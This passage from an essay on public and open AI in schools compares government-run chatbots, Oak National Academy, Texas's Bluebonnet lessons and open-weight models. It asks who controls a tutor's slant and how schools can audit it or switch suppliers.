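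### Four kinds of public or open AI

People use "public" and "open" loosely for four different arrangements. Each changes who controls some, but not all, of the seven layers described earlier.

| Arrangement | What changes hands | Who gains control | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly owned service | System prompt, approved sources, filters and student profiles | The ministry or agency that runs it | The model's training, if a company built the model |
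| Publicly owned model | Training data and post-training | The public body that trains it | The instructions that each tutor company or school adds |
| Open-weight model | Later post-training, updates, and where the model runs | Anyone with the computers and staff to run it | The original training, which comes with the download |
| Open curriculum | The text of the lessons | Anyone who wants to copy and edit them | How a tutor explains a lesson, and which version a school adopts |

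Suppose a ministry finds that its schools' tutor leaves the wage demand out of its account of the Seattle strike. If the ministry owns the service, it can add an instruction or a union document the same day. If the omission comes from the model's training, an instruction may not fully correct it, and the ministry would need the weights or the developer's help to retrain the model. With an open curriculum, a teacher can add the wage demand to the written lesson, but the tutor may still omit it in conversation. Anyone with one of these powers could also use it to remove the wage demand.

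Public models for schools are rare. China plans to build one, with political education as a priority. Public bodies at some distance from government can also build models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a general-purpose model with open weights and documented training data that outsiders can examine.

### Public chatbots on company models

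In October 2025, New South Wales opened its chatbot, NSWEduChat, to every public school student from Year 5 up. iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* reported that staff had used it for a year, after a trial in 50 schools. The chatbot asks students guiding questions instead of giving direct answers, according to Everingham's *NSW rolls out EduChat AI tool to all public school students*.

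The New South Wales Department of Education says that it designed and owns NSWEduChat. In *Unlock the game-changing capabilities of NSWEduChat*, it promises that data stays in Australia and that only the department can see it. But the service runs on Microsoft's cloud and uses a blend of language models. The department therefore controls the instructions and filters, while other organisations decided how the models learned history. South Australia shared more of the work by developing its own student chatbot, EdChat, in partnership with Microsoft, according to the South Australian Department for Education's *AI tool to roll out to all public high schools* (2025).

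Public ownership doesn't guarantee that the public will see the accounts. The New South Wales department calls its chatbot the "most cost-effective" one available to its schools, but taxpayers cannot check this without a price. According to InnovationAus, the same department failed to disclose a $56 million Microsoft contract for more than three years. The department attributed the delay to an administrative oversight. The contract was for software licences, not specifically for the chatbot.

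Germany's 16 states jointly own FWU, the nonprofit media institute that has developed the country's public school chatbot since 2024. The chatbot was called telli until May 2026, when trademark problems forced a change to AIS.chat, according to FWU's *Neuer Name für den KI-Chatbot* (2026). By August, schools in 12 states could use it. Each state decides which models to offer, and the choices have included Meta's Llama 3.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to FWU's *KI-Chatbot für öffentliche Schulen* (2026).

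In *Was genau hat der Senat mit KI-Systemen in unseren Schulen vor?*, Krüger (2026), a Green member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government how it would avoid depending on one supplier. The education ministry replied that the German states own the source code and could hire another company to run the chatbot. It had paid for the system through a national school technology programme, and did not give a total cost. IONOS, T-Systems and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary run the models, according to Schulportal Berlin, and representatives of all the states sit on the steering group.

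This arrangement gives the states bargaining power. If GPT left the wage demand out of its account of the strike and Claude did not, a state could drop GPT and keep the rest of the system. The state still could not use OpenAI's training data to find out why GPT omitted the demand. The models might also share a slant because they learned from much of the same web text.

The German chatbot also protects students' privacy unusually well. In Berlin, a teacher gives students a code, which several of them can share, and the browser deletes each conversation when they close the tab. No official could look up which students had asked about strikes. But a family that thought an answer was biased would have to save the conversation before closing the tab, because nobody else would have a copy. The planned checks may not catch the bias either, because Berlin's draft law would require a review of data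 protection after a year and then every three years, but no review of what the chatbot does for teaching.

Uruguay has combined public control with private software for much longer. Since 2007 its public agency, Ceibal, has given laptops or tablets to children in state schools. Ministries and the national school authority have seats on its board. But Ceibal bought its adaptive mathematics platform from a German company, Bettermarks, and schools have used Google's software under a national agreement. Such an agency can compare suppliers and negotiate for a whole country, which a single school cannot do, but a company still writes the code that picks each exercise.

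### Oak and the fear of a single supplier

England has put more effort into public lessons than into a public chatbot. Oak National Academy began in 2020 as an emergency source of online teaching during the pandemic. In September 2022 the government turned it into an arm's-length body, which means the state funds it and sets its aims while its own board and managers run it day to day. Oak now publishes complete lessons in every national curriculum subject for pupils aged 5 to 16. Teachers can use, change or ignore them.

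In September 2024 Oak launched Aila, an AI assistant that draws on these lessons to help teachers plan their own. Aila ran on an OpenAI model at launch, so it too depended on a company, though pupils do not use it directly.

Publishers have fought Oak since the beginning. Two trade bodies and the Society of Authors went to court in November 2022, arguing that the government's decision was irrational and an unlawful subsidy. In February 2026 a judge let them add a claim that ministers had failed to consult properly. BESA, one of the trade bodies, says in its *Update on Oak National Academy* (2026) that Oak had cost £53 million in three years. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Publishers 'misled' over DfE's rationale for Oak quango* that the court heard at a November hearing that the government had "misled" companies about its reasons.

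The publishers have a financial interest in the case. They once estimated that Oak would cost their members over £60 million in English, maths and science alone, according to Schools Week. But the Department for Education's *Market Impact Assessment* (2025) supports part of their argument. It concluded that Oak had probably led commercial suppliers to invest less in materials for British schools. It called the overall effect "modest" and could not attribute all of the market's recent decline to Oak. If enough suppliers left the market, though, teachers who disliked Oak's account of the Industrial Revolution would have fewer alternatives to buy.

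England is a long way from that point. In a government survey, only 12% of teachers said they had used Oak to plan lessons in 2023–24. Over 80% had used materials they made themselves, and two thirds had used paid-for materials. Oak's use has risen sharply since it began releasing better lessons in January 2024, so the 12% figure probably understates its present influence.

Teachers' organisations worry more about conformity than about sales. The Association of School and College Leaders saw Oak's new status as "a drift towards a government-approved curriculum". The National Education Union, which gave evidence for the publishers, says its research found that nearly half of teachers who had used Oak thought its resources suited their students poorly. The union also fears that AI planning tools will make lessons more standardised. Aila could have this effect even if its lessons were excellent,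 because thousands of teachers would start from similar drafts.

Oak's defenders reply that nobody has to use it. The Department for Education's *Independent Review of Oak National Academy* (2025) found that teachers valued the materials and always expected to adapt them. It attributed some of the opposition to a belief that Oak was tied to certain teaching methods, and recommended dropping "National Academy" from its name. The review was not entirely independent of government, since the reviewer ran another public body and civil servants supported the work. But teachers seem free to stop using Oak. Among those the department surveyed, 41% had used it less in 2023–24 than the year before and 27% had used it more.

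The critics' case has become stronger since then. According to the publishers, a February 2026 government policy paper gave Oak a role in both advising on the new national curriculum and hosting it. A head teacher might reasonably conclude that Oak's lessons are the official interpretation and press staff to use them, even though they would still be legally optional.

Oak's history also shows why the licence on public lessons matters. When Oak became a government body, some of the organisations that had written its early lessons withdrew them, and about a third of its lessons disappeared. Oak now publishes under the Open Government Licence, which permanently lets anyone copy and adapt the material. If a future minister had Oak rewrite its lesson on the General Strike of 1926, a union or a publisher could keep offering the old version. This works only for material that Oak had the right to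 license. *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Publishers Association demanded that Oak suspend Aila, claiming that Oak had built it with publishers' copyrighted work. Oak replied that the association had not identified any specific material.

England has chosen a mixture of public and private involvement for AI tutors that pupils will use themselves. In June 2026 the government picked six British companies as development partners, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). Six suppliers could protect schools better than one, provided each school can choose among them and switch. Protection would be much weaker if the government gave each company a different subject, or if all six built their tutors on the same model. A latent bias against strikers in that model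 could then appear in every product.

The contracts will also determine who controls the tutors. The government could insist that schools see each tutor's instructions and hear about changes in advance. It could also keep the right to approve the instructions, which would give ministers influence over six tutors at once.

### Texas and the Bluebonnet lessons

Texas shows most clearly that public ownership and an open licence do not end disputes about slant. Its education agency produced Bluebonnet Learning, a set of lessons in mathematics and kindergarten-to-fifth-grade reading. These are open materials, which state law defines as ones that people can freely use, modify and share. The reading lessons include Christian stories from the Bible. Critics say the lessons favour Christianity in public schools, which the Constitution forbids.

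The State Board of Education approved the lessons in November 2024 by eight votes to seven. One of the eight votes came from a Republican whom Governor Greg Abbott had temporarily appointed to a seat vacated by a Democrat.

The state defends the lessons as good, cheap, voluntary and open to inspection. Supporters told The Texas Tribune (*1 in 4 Texas school districts sign up for new Bible-infused curriculum*, 2025) that biblical references help students understand American and world history, and that the lessons cover a broad range of faiths. State officials pointed to the material on the abolition of slavery, the civil rights movement and the contributions of Black Texans. Religious references make up only a fraction of the reading course, and schools can skip them. Abbott stressed that parents can read everything online (Click2Houston, 2025).

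Some figures also support Texas's approach. The Texas Education Agency's *Open Education Resources (OER) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Legislative Report* (2026) says that the state's printed second-grade reading materials cost about half as much as one leading competitor's. In districts that used Bluebonnet, the share of students meeting their grade's standard improved by 0.6 percentage points more in maths and 0.2 points more in elementary reading than in other districts.

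These gains are very small. In reading, the difference is two extra students in every thousand. Districts also chose whether to adopt the lessons and may have changed other things in the same year, so the gains may not be due to the lessons. Districts that had already used a pilot version did better in elementary maths, gaining 2.6 points, perhaps because teachers need time to learn a new course. The agency that wrote the lessons produced all of these figures.

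The agency counted 619 school systems using at least one part of Bluebonnet in 2025–26, about half of the state's total. This figure does not measure how many chose the biblical material. According to KSST Radio, about 595 districts had planned as of June 2025 to use part of the programme, but only about 317 wanted the reading lessons. The San Antonio Report found that ten districts around San Antonio plan to use Bluebonnet in 2026–27, mostly for maths.

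Critics have concentrated on the money. The state offers districts $40 a student for any materials on its approved list and another $20 to help print open materials such as Bluebonnet, though news reports often describe the full $60 as payment for using Bluebonnet. The distinction matters in Fort Worth, which adopted the reading lessons while facing a $43 million deficit, according to Courier Texas (2025). With about 70,000 students, the district could get $4.2 million a year, nearly a tenth of the deficit. But it could have got $2.8 million of that with another approved course, so choosing Bluebonnet added at most $1.4 million. The district also has to spend the extra money on approved materials, the Dallas Observer noted, so the money could help with the deficit only by replacing spending the district had already planned.

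The incentive is stronger for a district that wants to write its own lessons, because it would lose the full $60. The state agency that wrote Bluebonnet also rates districts' performance and can replace their elected boards. Fort Worth was at risk of such a takeover when it adopted the reading lessons, and the agency announced one later that month. Even if nobody threatened the district, a board in that position has an obvious reason to choose the agency's course.

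Open access to Texas's Bluebonnet lessons gave critics good evidence but little power over whether districts adopted them. Jazmine Maldonado, a parent in Irving, spent hours reading the lessons and found what she considered out-of-place religious teaching. Her district adopted them anyway, which she told CBS News felt like "a betrayal" (*Critics of Texas' Bluebonnet Learning program say it crosses a line*). A parent worried about an AI tutor's treatment of Christianity would have had no text to cite.

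Openness probably helped districts more than individual parents. A district could read the whole programme and adopt the mathematics without the Bible stories, as many apparently did. The agency had also revised some lessons after public comments in 2024, though critics thought the Christian emphasis remained. Anyone could publish an edited version without the religious passages, but the board would presumably have to approve it before districts could use state money to buy it.

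By the tests used earlier, Bluebonnet looks more like a fiercely contested policy than capture. Texans can read the lessons, argue about them and vote for a different board. But districts that are short of money or afraid of a takeover find it harder to refuse the lessons, and once a district adopts them, its children are taught them even if their parents objected.

### What an open-weight model can and cannot do

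Downloading a model does not remove its slant. Nobody can tell from the weights, which are billions of numbers, how many hostile accounts of the Seattle strike the model learned from. The download also includes any refusals the model was trained to make. It does not include the separate filters that a Chinese chatbot company runs on its own servers, so a school that ran the model itself might get answers to more questions than users of the company's app, but those answers would not necessarily be more complete.

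A school system with its own copy of an open model can test exactly the version that its students use, asking about the strike thousands of times without the developer's permission. It can also save that version and repeat the audit ten years later, whereas Timoneda could not rerun the tests on Grok 3 after its owner withdrew the model. No company could change the saved copy overnight or add advertisements to it. But the copy would not receive improvements automatically either, so it may keep repeating mistakes that the developer has fixed.

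The school system can also retrain the model, as Waight and colleagues did, on a better collection of labour history or on one that leaves the unions out.

Running a model locally can also help with privacy. The University of Bremen's *ChatAI* lets students choose between open models and OpenAI's models. An academic computing centre runs the open models on its own servers and does not store conversations or share them with outside companies. If students choose an OpenAI model, Microsoft keeps their anonymised conversations on its servers for 30 days.

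Few schools could afford the computers and staff to run an open model themselves, so somebody else usually runs it for them. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has paid for a shared service for its universities since April 2026. According to TU Dortmund's *„Inferenz NRW“ ist gestartet*, it includes open-weight models from OpenAI, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. A ministry could offer schools a similar service, but teachers would then depend on the ministry's choice of models and might not be able to see the instructions it had added. A company can also build a closed tutor on an open model. Students would be no more able to inspect that tutor than one built on a closed model.

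Alibaba's model in that service is an embedding model, which turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. It does not hold conversations, but an AI tutor can use it to decide which of its approved documents to consult. If the model tended to rank the mayor's speeches above the union's leaflets, a student might get a one-sided answer even if the approved documents were balanced. Testing only the model that writes the answers would not locate that fault.

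Wikimedia Deutschland (2024) published recommendations from a group of teachers, lecturers and trainers who wanted governments to support educational AI built on open training data as well as open models. With open data, a historian could search a model's training data for text about Seattle and count how much of it came from employers' newspapers. This would be the best available evidence about the source of a latent bias. The historian would still have to test the tutor to find out how the bias affected its answers. A ministry might also have to accept a less capable model, since the strongest ones come from companies that keep their data secret.

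### Conditions that may matter more than ownership

An arm's-length board protects lessons from ministers only if ministers cannot easily choose its members, cut its budget or redefine its job. Oak describes itself as "operationally independent", but its founding agreement says it should be strategically aligned with government, which is reasonable for a body that spends public money. This arrangement leaves Oak's managers free to choose the examples in a lesson on strikes, but a minister who disliked those examples could still cut Oak's funding or appoint more sympathetic people. A single appointment can matter, as in the Texas vote, where the board would have split seven to seven without the governor's appointee.

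Germany's arrangement looks safer against capture by a national government, because 16 states with different ruling parties own the institute that runs the chatbot. A chancellor who wanted the chatbot to teach a patriotic version of history would have to persuade many political opponents. The arrangement offers less protection against a single state government, which already chooses the models for its own schools.

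When there are several suppliers, schools can switch away from lessons they don't want, whether those come from a company or a ministry. Having a choice helps little if the alternatives are tied together, as Google has tied its search engine to its AI. Publicly funded lessons can reduce the number of suppliers, as Oak may have done, but they can also increase it. A small company that cannot afford to write a full history course could build a tutor on Oak's lessons without paying for them, and compete on how well the tutor explains them.

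Teachers' freedom to depart from the material may be the most useful condition, because it can work even when the board has failed and there is only one supplier. In Berlin, teachers decide for themselves whether to use the state's chatbot. England's teachers can rewrite an Oak lesson or write their own. Texas says that Bluebonnet's scripted lessons reduce planning time, which may well help a new teacher with 25 seven-year-olds. Adoption is voluntary under the law, but the district makes that choice, and its teachers may then have to follow the script.

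An open curriculum supports this freedom because a teacher who has read the lesson on the strike can add what it omits. Public ownership of a tutor doesn't help her do this unless she can also read some of its conversations with students.

Finally, a school system needs to be able to move its lessons and records elsewhere. Mongolia is trying to arrange this in advance. Its government owns the national learning platform, as well as the more than 700 lesson plans and 4,900 practice questions that its new AI assistant for teachers draws on. According to the World Bank's *Scaling AI in Education Systems*, building such systems from separate, reusable parts limits dependence on any one supplier. If the assistant proved poor, Mongolia could in principle connect the same lessons to another model. However, the design doesn't help a teacher who wants to leave the government's platform. It also links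 each student's records across databases, which would make political monitoring easier.

The ability to leave a provider is most useful when somebody has practised leaving. Germany could test how portable its chatbot is by having a second company run it for a few schools. Oak could invite an outside group to copy its history course and publish a rival version. Either test would be a small burden compared with discovering, after a change of government or a sudden price rise, that nobody else could make the system work.
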